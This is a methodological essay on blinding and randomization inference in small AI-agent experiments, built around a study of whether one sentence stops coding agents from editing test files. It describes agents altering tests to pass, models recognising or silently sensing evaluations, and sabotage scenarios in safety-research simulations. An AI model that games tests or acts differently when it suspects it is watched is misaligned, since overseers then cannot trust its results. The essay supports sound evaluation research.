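In *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026) examine women's guesses about whether they had received a real or a sham procedure. The real procedure scrapes the lining of the womb to try to make pregnancy more likely, while the sham never enters the womb. The index was 0.51 for women who had the real procedure and 0.23 for those who had the sham. Pain was an obvious clue, averaging 4.5 out of 10 in the scratching group and 1.4 in the sham group. Whether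 a woman became pregnant also seems to have affected her guess. Among women in the scratching group whom the researchers asked at the end, all 9 who had become pregnant guessed that they had received the real procedure, compared with 29 of the 57 who hadn't. In the sham group, 5 of 8 pregnant women guessed the same, compared with 15 of 62 others. The trials had found no evidence that scratching affected pregnancy.

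In the test-file study, a guesser that looks only at the outcome could produce the whole result. Suppose the agent edits the tests in 60 percent of trials without the sentence and 20 percent with it, and nothing leaks. If the guesser answers "with the sentence" whenever the test file is intact, it will be right in 80 percent of the trials with the sentence and 60 percent of those without, or 16.8 of 24 on average. Its index is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, which equals the treatment effect, so the blinding will appear worse when the sentence has a larger effect.

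To separate the two explanations, the experimenter can show the guesser each transcript only up to the agent's first change to a file. If the guesser beats chance on these partial transcripts, the outcome can't be the reason. The passages the guesser cites also help. A folder name or an odd log entry points to a leak, while "the agent left the tests alone" points to the treatment. A remark like "I shouldn't touch the tests" probably comes from the sentence itself. None of these traces affects a program that compares files, but a human or model grader could use any of them.

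### Recognising the treatment or the test

Even without labels, an agent that reads the sentence about test files may conclude that somebody is watching for edits. It may also recognise the whole task as a test, whichever condition it is in. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Let $a$ be the share of trials in which the agent recognises a test, $u$ its rate of editing the test file when it doesn't, and $v$ its rate when it does. The rate that the study observes in a condition is

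$$(1-a)\,u+a\,v$$

Suppose the agent never edits the file when it suspects a test, so $v=0$. If it recognises 40 percent of trials as tests in both conditions, and the sentence lowers $u$, the edit rate when it suspects nothing, from 50 to 25 percent, the observed rates will be 30 and 15 percent. The comparison is fair, but the 15-point difference understates the sentence's 25-point effect when the agent suspects nothing.

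Unequal recognition causes more trouble. Suppose $u$ is 50 percent with or without the sentence, but the sentence raises recognition from 20 to 40 percent. The observed rates are then 40 and 30 percent. Because of random assignment, the 10-point difference is still a fair estimate of the sentence's effect in this study. But it does not show that the agent obeyed the rule, or that the sentence would help in ordinary use.

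A model can recognise a test from the task or from its surroundings. Souly and colleagues separated the two while testing whether Claude models and GPT-5 would sabotage safety research. They took records of their institute's everyday use of Claude Code, had a model summarise the tasks, and reran them in a simulation where a model played the user and made up the tool results. Three Claude models then tried to tell the simulated transcripts from the real ones. The simulated surroundings were fairly convincing, since most of the models did no better than chance and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time.

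The sabotage scenarios ran in the same simulation, but the models still distinguished them from real use. Their explanations often mentioned how sensitive and consequential the situation was. Souly and colleagues think some of this is unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet give models such tasks in ordinary work. They also argue that suspicion caused by the task does less harm if the same tasks occur in deployment, since the model would become suspicious there too.

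A blocked study gives both conditions the same tasks and surroundings, so on average these should make the system equally likely to recognize a test in either condition. The condition itself can still make recognition more likely. Järviniemi and colleagues measured this for three Claude 4.5 models by independently varying 12 features of their settings and recording how often the models voiced suspicion. A conflict between the model's goal and its users' goals, or a threat to replace the model, changed the odds of voiced suspicion by at most a factor of two. Human oversight of the model's actions, and whether those actions could succeed, had effects of similar size, which surprised the researchers.

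Doubling the odds would raise a rate of 20 percent to 33 percent. With twelve trials per condition, that is an increase from about two or three trials to four, which is too small to detect reliably but large enough to affect a modest result.

When a study reuses a famous psychology experiment, the model may recognize it, because it has probably read about the experiment and its usual result. In an unreviewed preprint of August 2026, one open-weight model sided with a wrong majority in most trials when the prompt named the classic conformity experiment, but never when the prompt presented the task as routine. The change of prompt didn't affect two other models. This is weak evidence about recognition, since the model may have treated the name as an instruction to conform. Still, a prompt shouldn't name the effect the researcher hopes to measure.

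### Awareness that a model does not voice

A transcript search finds only what a model writes down. In the AISI case study, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned a possible test in 12.7 percent of cases without reasoning and 17.1 percent with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 26.5 percent without reasoning and 36.3 percent with it. GPT-5 never mentioned a possible test, but Souly and colleagues couldn't read its reasoning.

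Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a linear probe, which scores a model's internal activity along one direction, to separate test questions from real users' messages in six open-weight models. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe at each model's best layer would rank them correctly more than 70 percent of the time. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the probe barely predicted which answers would contain one. The correlation stayed below 0.19 and was usually no better than for a random direction.

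The probe may have picked up something other than awareness, because the test questions and the users' messages came from collections that differ in style and subject. Choosing the strongest of many layers also makes its result look better. However, Heidari and colleagues found that pushing the activity of three models towards the "test" end of the direction increased the awareness expressed in their outputs, so the direction has some connection with awareness.

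Asking a model afterwards whether it was being evaluated can give a different result from counting its unprompted remarks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI results for two successive Claude models. When AISI asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. But the share of cases in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent, so a drop in such remarks doesn't show that models recognize fewer evaluations.

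Donnelly and colleagues also tested whether existing tools could detect when a model silently recognises a test. They trained a model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried ten linear probes and two other families of methods on the model's internal activity before the symbol appeared. None could reliably predict the symbol, so such tools are unlikely to settle whether the system in a small study can tell the conditions apart.

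It is also uncertain how much this awareness changes behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues review experiments in which strengthening or removing the awareness altered how safely models acted, and others in which adding or deleting remarks expressing it had little effect on the answers of open-weight models.

### What to do after a positive check

If a label leaked, the experimenter should fix the leak and start again with a new schedule and new identifiers. The old trials can't count towards the new study, because some of them ran under different circumstances. She should report the abandoned attempt and explain why she stopped it. She should also set the rule for restarting in advance and apply it before anyone compares the outcomes. Otherwise, a disappointing result may lead her to treat a weak clue as a good reason to restart.

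If the agent seems to recognise the test or the treatment, awareness should be measured as a separate outcome. After recording whether the agent edited the file, the script asks the same question in every trial, such as whether the session was part of an evaluation. The question may itself suggest the idea to the model, so the difference between conditions is more informative than the overall rate of yes answers. The difference will still be uncertain. If 6 of 12 agents with the sentence say yes and 3 of 12 without it do, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40 percent of the time, ignoring the blocks.

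Dropping trials in which an agent became suspicious can bias the comparison, just as dropping crashed trials can, because the sentence may have caused the suspicion. Evaluation software can drop such trials without anyone intending it. In the AISI simulation, the model running each scenario could rewind the conversation and try again after the other model voiced awareness. Souly and colleagues therefore reported awareness separately for the last version of a conversation, for any version, and as an average over all versions.

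A follow-up study can randomise both the sentence and a note saying that the session is an evaluation. Half the trials would include the note, and each block of four trials would contain all four combinations of note and sentence. Such notes can have a strong effect. In Donnelly and colleagues' specially trained model, one raised the rate of the § symbol from 2.8 to 51.4 percent on an instruction-following benchmark. If the sentence reduces edits by about the same amount with and without the note, unequal recognition is a less likely explanation for the sentence's effect.

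Another option is to give the other condition a neutral sentence of similar length and tone, such as a request not to change the project's README file. Both agents then see a rule, which may make them more equally suspicious. But the study then measures whether a rule about tests works better than a rule about something else.

When none of this is practical, the experimenter has to make a narrower claim. They can report that the sentence reduced test editing among agents that could probably tell they were in an evaluation, state how often agents in each condition voiced suspicion of this, and leave open how large the effect would be in ordinary work.

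## Blinding operators, graders, analysts and human participants

Even if nothing in the agent's environment reveals its condition, the people who run, grade and analyse the trials can bias the result, because they usually hope for a particular outcome. In a small study one researcher may do all three jobs, but it still helps to treat them separately, since each involves different decisions and requires hiding different information.

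### Where knowledge of the condition does damage

An operator decides whether a stalled trial has failed, whether the service was at fault and whether to run the trial again. Written rules for crashed trials settle most cases but not all. Suppose the test-file sentence has no effect, and agents edit the tests in 6 of 12 trials under each condition. In two of the six trials with both the sentence and edits, the connection dropped briefly. An operator who hopes the sentence works might discard both as faulty while keeping similar trials from the other condition. That leaves edits in 4 of 10 trials with the sentence and 6 of 12 without it, so the sentence seems to reduce editing by 10 percentage points. Whoever judges faults should see error messages and timings, but not the instructions or the outcome.

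Graders decide what counts as an edit. Suppose the agent changed the test file and then restored it in three of the 12 trials in each condition. A grader who calls this harmless in the trials with the sentence and cheating in the others creates a gap of 25 percentage points. Model graders get the same borderline cases, and experiments show that labels affect their judgments too.

An analyst chooses which trials to exclude and which outcome to put first. The test-file study could count any edit, only edits that survive to the end, or disabled tests, for example. With five independent outcomes, each tested at the 5 percent level, a sentence that has no effect will produce at least one "significant" result in 23 percent of studies. A plan written in advance removes most of this freedom. To make the remaining choices blind, the analyst can pair the real scores with a dummy schedule, generated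 by the same code with a different seed. She writes the whole analysis on this scrambled data, so she cannot knowingly favour the sentence, and once the code is final, runs it with the real schedule.

Blinding is easier to break when the conditions are labeled "A" and "B". EQUATOR Network's *20b. How blinding was achieved*, part of the CONSORT guidance, warns that with a fixed code, unmasking one participant can unmask all of them. In the test-file study, one remark such as "I was told not to touch the tests" in a group A transcript would reveal the condition of all 24 trials.

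### A blind grading procedure

For the test-file study, blind grading could work like this:

1. A script exports what the grader needs from each trial: the task, the original tests, the agent's commands and its changes to files. It masks the sentence and any quotation of it, as in the guessing test, and removes all condition names.
2. The script shuffles the 24 transcripts, so that each grader meets both conditions in mixed order.
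3. It draws a new set of random labels for each grader. If one grader works out what "K7" was, this tells the others nothing.
4. Each grader scores every transcript alone and gives a reason for each score.
5. The script stores the scores in a file that nobody can change unnoticed, for instance by publishing its hash.
6. Only then does it join the scores to the conditions.

Each grader should mark all the transcripts, because graders differ in strictness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had twelve models mark school essays and found that the harshest and the most lenient were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1,000. On another set of essays, the models' spread was 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1 percent. If one model graded the trials with the sentence and another graded the rest, a gap of that size would look like an effect of the sentence. Checking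 that the graders' scores correlate doesn't rule this out, because a harsh grader and a lenient one can rank the work in the same order.

Blinding human graders can require disguising the models' answers. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared eight models with people who sat a Thai bar exam. The researchers prompted the models to write like a student working by hand, copied the answers into the same kind of booklet the human candidates used, gave all 50 participants code names and shuffled the booklets. Nobody told the three examiners that some answers came from models. Each examiner marked one question for all 50 participants, so differences in strictness between examiners affected people and models equally.

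SPECFORM, Panossian's study of how a text's layout affects the programs that models build from it, made it possible to check that scoring came before unblinding. The scoring functions received opaque request numbers, the block, neutral names for the two models and for the two slots in the block, and anonymous names for the five accounts. They had no access to the layouts, the wordings or the models' real names. Each block had its own random assignment, so a slot name had no fixed meaning across blocks. The software computed all the scores, wrote them to a record and stored the record's hash before it used the real labels. It was also set to reject the record if it contained a real label.

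A program did all this scoring, so the precaution guards against bias from the researcher, who might otherwise suspect the scores only when they contradict the theory, and then "correct" the scoring code. Panossian could still have found a real error after unblinding, but the stored hash would have exposed any change to the scores.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took similar precautions with model graders in *Emergi-PersonaOS*. Their software gives a model a lasting personality, and they tested it by having the model reply as the main character of the television series *Young Sheldon* in 48 scenes. They compared the full system with versions that lacked some of its parts, such as the memory of earlier episodes. For each scene they drew three replies per version, and a grading model rated each reply in three separate calls. Each call used its own random labels for the versions. A program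 restored the real names only after all the ratings were in, and it was set to exclude any scene with a missing or duplicated label.

The graders also had to pass an admission check before they could rate anything. Fu and colleagues gave them ten pairs of examples with planted errors, including invented evidence, use of information from later in the story, and text that gave away the condition. The team repeated the check before two later stages of grading. A test-file study could likewise require graders to catch the problems in a handful of made-up transcripts before they rate real ones. In one transcript the agent edits the tests and then restores them, in another it switches the tests off, and in a third a folder name reveals the condition.

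The three graders' ratings agreed well, with a coefficient of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement). But all three were the same model, which had also written the replies and the reference answers, so their agreement shows only that the model was consistent, and it could be consistently wrong. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and plan to add human ratings. Random labels also couldn't hide the style of the replies, so a grader could probably tell which version had been given a personality. In one scene, the version that saw only the current dialogue gave a bland, polite defence of the character's university, while the full system told the visitor that she knew nothing about the physics department there.

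### When the transcript gives the condition away

In the test-file study, an agent might write, "The rules forbid changing test.py, so I'll fix the parser instead." Deleting the first half leaves an odd gap, and the second half still hints at the rule.

The simplest is to show the grader less of the transcript. Whether the agent changed the tests depends on its commands and the files, so the grader may not need the agent's comments at all. It also helps to replace a broad question, such as whether the agent cheated, with narrow ones. Did the test file differ from the original at any time? Did it differ at the end? Did all the original tests run? A grader who guesses the condition has less room to act on the guess. Where the outcome depends on the agent's reasoning, for instance whether it meant to deceive, no editing will hide the condition completely. The study should then report how many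 transcripts gave it away in each condition, and whether the result holds without them as well as with them. (As with trials in which an agent suspects a test, the analysis that keeps them all should remain the main one.)

Withholding too much information can make graders less accurate. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested model graders that looked for errors in generated text, with and without its source material. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a grader flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so that guessing scores 0.5. On one collection, the best grader without the sources reached 0.587, while the worst grader with them reached 0.775. The study calls graders without the sources "blind", but here the word means unaware of the condition. A grader in the test-file study should not be told the condition but has to see the task, the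 specification and the original tests.

A researcher can also measure how much a condition label changes a model grader's scores. She gives the grader each transcript twice in separate sessions, once with a note that the agent had the rule and once with a note that it didn't, regardless of which is true. If the scores don't change, a few transcripts that reveal their condition are less of a worry. If they change by about as much as the study's effect, the result depends on the blinding, and the study needs narrower questions or another grader.

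### How labels shift model graders

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models to rate the writing quality of four documents he had written, on a scale from 0 to 10. The text of each document stayed the same, but the file name was either Document.md or the same name with "from" and Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini added. Each model rated each combination of document and file name 152 times in random order, for a total of 10,944 calls costing about $36.

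Naming an AI model as the author, instead of Sergey or nobody, had a small average effect, lowering the mark by 0.09 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon and raising it by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Within a single document, though, changing the name moved the average mark by up to 0.39 points with Sol, 0.68 with Argon and 0.85 with Sonnet. Sonnet's 0.85 is 44 percent of the gap between the documents it rated best and worst. Compared with naming its two rivals, naming Claude lowered Sonnet's mark for one document by 0.56 points and raised it for another by 0.75.

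This variation is a problem for small studies because a bias that differs between documents averages out over hundreds of tasks but not over six. In Popov's data, the part of Sonnet's bias that varied between documents had a standard deviation of 0.22 points. Averaging over six tasks would reduce that to about 0.09, which is still nearly as large as the part that was the same for all documents (0.11). Popov notes that four documents are too few to estimate these figures precisely.

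Removing the label is safer than measuring the bias once and subtracting it, because the bias can change with the set-up. In one exploratory comparison, adding Claude's name to a document raised the mark Sonnet gave by 0.69 points in the main set-up. When Sonnet ran inside Anthropic's software, the name made no difference if the text was in the prompt and lowered the mark by 0.28 points if Sonnet opened the text as a file.

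A label can change an AI grader's scores even if it doesn't name a specific model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then rate such selections on a seven-point scale. Because all the models chose from the same sentences, none could recognise its own writing style. The researchers paired each model's own selections with selections by other models that it had rated about equally without labels. They then told the model, truly or falsely, that a selection was its own or came from another language model. Across 4,800 runs, selections labelled as the model's own averaged about 4.9 and the rest about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. The difference was in the same direction for all ten models.

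In the unlabelled part of that experiment, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average marks. This preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two models that gave nearly everything the same few marks. Chae and colleagues studied story ingredients, so the size of the effect may not carry over to transcripts of coding agents. But leaving out the agent's name takes no extra work when the grader and the agent are the same model.

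Asking graders to explain their scores doesn't reliably expose such influences. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of answers and asked models to pick the better one. The models favoured answers labelled as coming from an expert, followed by those from a human, a language model and an unknown source. They also favoured answers with a recent date, but seldom mentioned either label in their written reasons. On one collection, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o, an older model, picked the first answer by 30 percentage points, yet it never mentioned the dates in its reasons.

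There is less evidence on telling a grader what result to expect. The closest case is in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), which used models to score other models' descriptions of short film clips. The scoring prompt included the average score that people had received for each clip. An audit found that no human rater had seen these averages, and concluded that including them raised the scores. The study then compared the scores with the same human averages, so the comparison was partly circular. In a related experiment, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) presented answers in three ways: alone, with a note that the answer was a revision, and with that note plus the attempt number and an earlier score. It concludes that seeing earlier scores compromises a grader's independence. A grader in the test-file study should therefore not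 learn the hypothesis, the results so far, or that a trial is a repeat.

### The clinical evidence on blinding

Medicine has decades of data on whether such precautions change results, and the answer has become less clear over time. In 1995 Kenneth Schulz and colleagues examined 250 clinical trials from 33 meta-analyses, which statistically combine trials on the same question. Trials that concealed the allocation poorly exaggerated the odds ratio by 41 percent on average compared with trials that concealed it well. With an exaggeration of that size, a useless treatment would seem to lower a 50 percent risk to 37 percent. Trials that were not double-blind exaggerated the odds ratio by 17 percent.

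Later studies with more data found smaller differences. In 2012 Jelena Savović and colleagues combined 1,973 trials from 234 meta-analyses. On average, trials with inadequate or unclear concealment exaggerated treatment effects by 7 percent, and trials without double-blinding exaggerated them by 13 percent. The exaggeration was larger for outcomes that involve judgement. In 2020 the MetaBLIND study examined the blinding of patients, care providers and outcome assessors separately, using 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses. It found no average difference between trials with and without blinding. For assessors of subjective outcomes, the ratio of estimated effects between the two kinds of trial was 1.01, where 1 means no difference, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18.

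These comparisons can't show that blinding is unnecessary, because nobody assigned blinding at random. Trials without it may differ in their size, funding or general care, and such differences can hide an effect of blinding or create a false one. An average near zero can also conceal exaggeration in some fields and understatement in others. The researchers also had to work out from published reports who was blinded. Lang and Stroup (2020), in *Who knew?*, cite a study of 83 trials described as double-blind, 41 of which didn't identify any blinded group. If many trials end up in the wrong category, a real difference will look smaller.

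A more direct test compares blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected 21 such trials in 2012, all with subjective yes-or-no outcomes, and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by an average of 36 percent. These trials may be unusual, since researchers are more likely to use both kinds of assessor when they expect a problem. They are still the best evidence on the case that matters most here, a grader judging borderline transcripts. Blinding a grader is also far easier in an AI study than in a hospital, so even a modest risk of bias justifies it.

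### Why "double-blind" is too vague

Lang and Stroup list eleven groups who might not know the assignment in a clinical trial, from patients and pharmacists to the people who write the article. "Double-blind" could therefore refer to any of 55 pairs. Ninety-one physicians gave 17 different combinations of blinded groups as the term's meaning, and 25 textbooks gave nine. Lang and Stroup want researchers to drop "single", "double" and "triple" and report in a table who was blinded, to what, by what method, and whether the blinding held.

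The last item is the one that researchers most often leave out. Among 300 reports of blinded clinical trials cited by EQUATOR Network, only 8 percent mentioned the risk that someone might have learned the assignment. A completed table for the test-file study might look like this:

| Role | What the study hid | How | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The condition's name, not the sentence | Same paths and names in every trial | Yes |
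| Operator | Condition and outcome | Screen showed only running, finished or stopped | Yes |
| Person who judged faults | Condition and outcome | Saw only error messages and timings | Yes |
| Human grader | Condition | Edited transcripts, random labels | No: two transcripts mentioned the rule |
| Model grader | Condition, hypothesis, name of the agent's model | Edited transcripts, a new session for each | No: same two transcripts |
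| Analyst | Condition, until the script was final | Dummy schedule | Yes |

A researcher working alone would have to write "same person" in several rows and admit that she could have looked at the schedule even though it was encrypted.

### Studies of people who use AI

Some AI studies assign people to work with or without a model. The participants can't be blinded, since they notice at once whether they have it. Those who get the model may feel lucky and try harder, while those who don't may feel cheated and give up. No convincing placebo exists, because a fake assistant that gives useless answers would slow people down. The people who measure the outcome can still be blinded to who had the model.

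*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the trial that took its random assignment from the NIST beacon. The trial tested whether models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone took a four-hour course on using such models before being assigned to a group, so that a lack of practice wouldn't hold back those who got them.

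An independent statistician randomly assigned people within the morning and afternoon sessions and stored the assignments in a database that hid them from the staff. Each participant had a code such as WZQZ, which didn't reveal the order of enrolment, and a nickname such as "Wise Wolf" for daily use. Two coordinators who collected the samples knew the groups, but they didn't help design the study, assess the samples or analyse the data. The team mixed samples from both groups into batches before testing, so that nobody could infer a sample's group from when it arrived. It also finished the analysis plan and code before any analyst learned the assignments.

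This last precaution proved useful. After the study ended but before unblinding, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original value, because they had supplied too little material for anyone to reach the old one. Readers would have had good reason to distrust this change if the researchers had known which group it helped.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio between the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models greatly helping or greatly hindering participants. The team had planned for success rates of 40.4 and 18.8 percent. Blinding protected the comparison from bias but could not fix the imprecision caused by so few successes.

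In one of the individual tasks, growing cells, the strength of the result depended on which participants were included in the analysis. Among all participants, 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent (p = 0.025). An analyst who wanted a positive result could have presented the second comparison as the main one. The team had committed to using the first, and a committee that didn't know the assignments decided who met the attendance rule.

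The effect of participants knowing their own assignment is harder to determine. There is no sign that people dropped out because their assignment disappointed them, since 13 people with models and 12 without missed the attendance threshold. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration. But between the second week and the eighth, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that they had. The two groups also worked in separate rooms, so any difference between the rooms would have affected the comparison. Four people in the group without models admitted using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

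Researchers who run such studies regard the problem as unsolved. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 of them about 16 studies with a median of 110 participants. The nine difficulties that emerged include interference between participants and expectancy effects, in which people's beliefs about the treatment change how they perform. Paskov and colleagues judge that earlier fields faced both problems, but that those fields' standard remedies are inadequate for language models. This is the team's own assessment of the interviews, and two of its members also worked on the biology trial. Only one of the 16 interviewees came from an AI company.

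Participants' impressions are a poor substitute for a measured outcome. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, but they had taken 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

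When METR continued this research with newer tools, knowledge of the treatment began to affect who took part. METR announced in February 2026 that it was changing the design because more developers were refusing to join a study that would make them do some of their work without AI. Others joined but didn't submit the tasks they least wanted to do without it. The comparison among the submitted tasks is still fair, because they were randomly assigned to conditions after the developers submitted them. But the missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so the study would underestimate its benefit. Concealing the next assignment can't prevent this, because the developers were avoiding any chance of having to work without AI. A partial remedy is to draw the tasks from a list made before the developers heard of the study, and to count every task they decline.

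## Analysing a small blocked study

At the end of the test-file study, the experimenter has 24 outcomes, each 0 or 1, and a schedule showing which trials had the sentence. Her analysis should follow the design by comparing the actual result only with results that the schedule could have produced. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) explains that for a blocked experiment, this means shuffling the condition labels within each block and never between blocks. If each session received a single condition, she shuffles whole sessions.

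Fisher introduced this reasoning in 1935 with a tea-tasting experiment. A colleague claimed she could tell whether the milk or the tea had gone in first, so he prepared four cups each way and presented them in random order. Eight cups can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways. Someone who was only guessing would sort them all correctly with probability 1/70, which is the p-value for a perfect score.

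### The exact test

The test starts from the sharp null hypothesis, which claims that the sentence changes no trial's outcome:

$$Y_i(1)=Y_i(0)\quad\text{for every trial } i$$

Under this hypothesis, an agent that edited the tests without the sentence would also have edited them with it. The 24 outcomes are then fixed numbers, and only the labels depend on chance. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) quotes the statistician Donald Rubin's description of the method as a "stochastic proof by contradiction". The analyst assumes that the sentence does nothing and works out how unusual the result would then be, using the same shuffles as the guessing test:

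1. Before seeing the results, choose a measure. Here it is the number of edits in the twelve trials with the sentence.
2. Keep the 24 outcomes as they are, reassign the labels in each of the 46,656 ways the schedule allowed, and count the edits under the "with" label each time.
3. The one-sided p-value is the share of assignments with as few edits as the real one, or fewer. The real assignment is included in this share.

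SPECFORM's test went through all 65,536 assignments of its 16 blocks in the same way. Larger studies have too many assignments to list (20 blocks of four allow about 3.7 × 10¹⁵), so the analyst draws, say, 9,999 at random. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the p-value stays valid if she adds the assignment the study actually used as the 10,000th.

Suppose the study ends like this:

| Block | Edits without the sentence (of 2) | Edits with it (of 2) | Total |
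|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 10 | 4 | 14 |

Shuffling the labels doesn't change the total number of edits in a block, so that total limits how many can fall in the "with" trials. If a block has one edit, the "with" trials get 0 or 1, with equal probability. If it has three, they get 1 or 2, also with equal probability. If it has two, they get 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

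The smallest possible number of edits under the "with" label is therefore 3. It requires the lower value in all four blocks with odd totals and in both blocks with two edits, which has probability

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^4\left(\tfrac16\right)^2=\tfrac{1}{576}$$

To get 4 edits, one block must give one more than its minimum. If it is one of the four odd blocks, the probability is 4/576 in all. If it is one of the blocks with two edits, the probability is 2 × (1/2)⁴ × (1/6) × (2/3) = 8/576. The one-sided p-value is

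$$\frac{1+4+8}{576}=\frac{13}{576}\approx0.023$$

or 1,053 of the 46,656 assignments. The two-sided p-value, which also counts results equally extreme in the other direction, is 0.045. The experimenter should decide beforehand which of the two to report. Both assume that she also fixed the number of trials in advance, since repeated looks at the data need a correction.

In a study this small, the p-value moves in large steps. If one more agent given the sentence had edited the tests, and one fewer agent without it, with every block's total unchanged, the one-sided p-value would have been 69/576, or 0.12.

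### What the blocks change

An analyst who ignored the blocks would use Fisher's exact test, which compares 10 of 12 with 4 of 12 across all 2,704,156 ways to assign the sentence to 12 of the 24 trials. *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (2015) shows that this is the right randomisation test when the experimenter assigned the conditions without blocks. Here, most of the assignments it counts could not have occurred because of the blocks, and it gives a one-sided p-value of 0.018, slightly below the correct 0.023.

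The unblocked value is lower because the six tasks happened to be more alike than random groups of four trials would be. Shuffling within such blocks makes the number of edits vary slightly more (a standard deviation of 1.29 instead of 1.23), so a total of 4 is a little less surprising.

The blocked test can give a smaller p-value than Fisher's test when the tasks differ more. Suppose the six blocks had 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 edits without the sentence and 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 with it. Three blocks then have three edits in total, and three have one. Every block has as few edits with the sentence as its total allows. If the sentence had no effect, the probability of this would be (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or 0.016. Fisher's test on 9 of 12 against 3 of 12 gives 0.020.

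The gap becomes large when agents always edit the tests on some tasks and never do on others. Suppose all four agents edit the tests in two blocks and none do in another two. In the remaining two blocks, both agents without the sentence edit the tests and neither agent with it does. The blocked p-value is (1/6)² = 1/36, or 0.028. Fisher's test uses only the totals, 8 of 12 agents without the sentence and 4 of 12 with it, and gives 0.11.

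The four unanimous blocks contribute nothing to the blocked test, because swapping labels among identical outcomes doesn't change the test statistic. *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of the average treatment effect* (Glimm, 2026) gives a variance formula for this kind of test that leads to the same conclusion. A block with edit rate $p$ contributes in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1.

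Unanimous blocks still belong in the estimate. The sentence made a difference of 100 points in two blocks and none in four, so the average across all six is 33 points. Dropping the unanimous blocks would leave the p-value unchanged but triple the estimated effect.

Because the schedule used blocks, the blocked test is the one to report, even when its p-value is slightly larger than the unblocked test's. An analyst may not run both tests and report whichever gives the smaller p-value.

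### From "some effect" to an average effect

A small p-value counts against the sharp null hypothesis that the sentence changed nothing in any trial. Strictly, the sentence could still have prevented edits in some trials and caused as many in others. The researcher usually wants to reject the weaker hypothesis that the average effect is zero, and a test of the sharp null doesn't automatically do this.

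*On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and equal chances of either condition, the randomisation test is also a valid test of zero average effect at any sample size. The proofs cover complete randomisation without blocks, independent coin flips and matched pairs. For matched pairs, the randomisation test is the same as McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs whose two outcomes differ and treats each as a coin toss.

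Blocks of four are not among these cases. Glimm shows that when both conditions have equal numbers, the blocked test is valid for the average effect, however much the effect varies between blocks. This validity is only approximate, though, and the approximation is better in large studies. For a small study with blocks of four, the exact interval described below can settle the question.

When outcomes are on a scale, such as a grader's marks from 0 to 10, rather than yes or no, the test can reject a zero average effect too often, as an example from Sudijono and colleagues shows. Ritzwoller and colleagues recommend dividing the difference by a suitable estimate of its standard error in every shuffle. The test is then approximately valid for averages in large samples and remains exact for the sharp null.

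### Estimates and intervals

The estimate is the average of the six block differences, which is 50 percentage points in the worked result. With complete blocks, this equals the difference between the overall rates, 10 of 12 and 4 of 12. If some blocks have lost trials, the analyst should compute the difference within each block and weight it by the block's size.

An exact confidence interval for the average effect on the 24 trials is harder to compute because each trial is missing the outcome it would have had under the other condition. *Fast Algorithms for Exact Confidence Intervals in Randomized Experiments with Binary Outcomes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a method that tries each possible value of the average effect. For each value, it fills in the missing outcomes in every way that produces that average and runs a randomisation test on each completed table. The interval includes the value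 if at least one table is not rejected.

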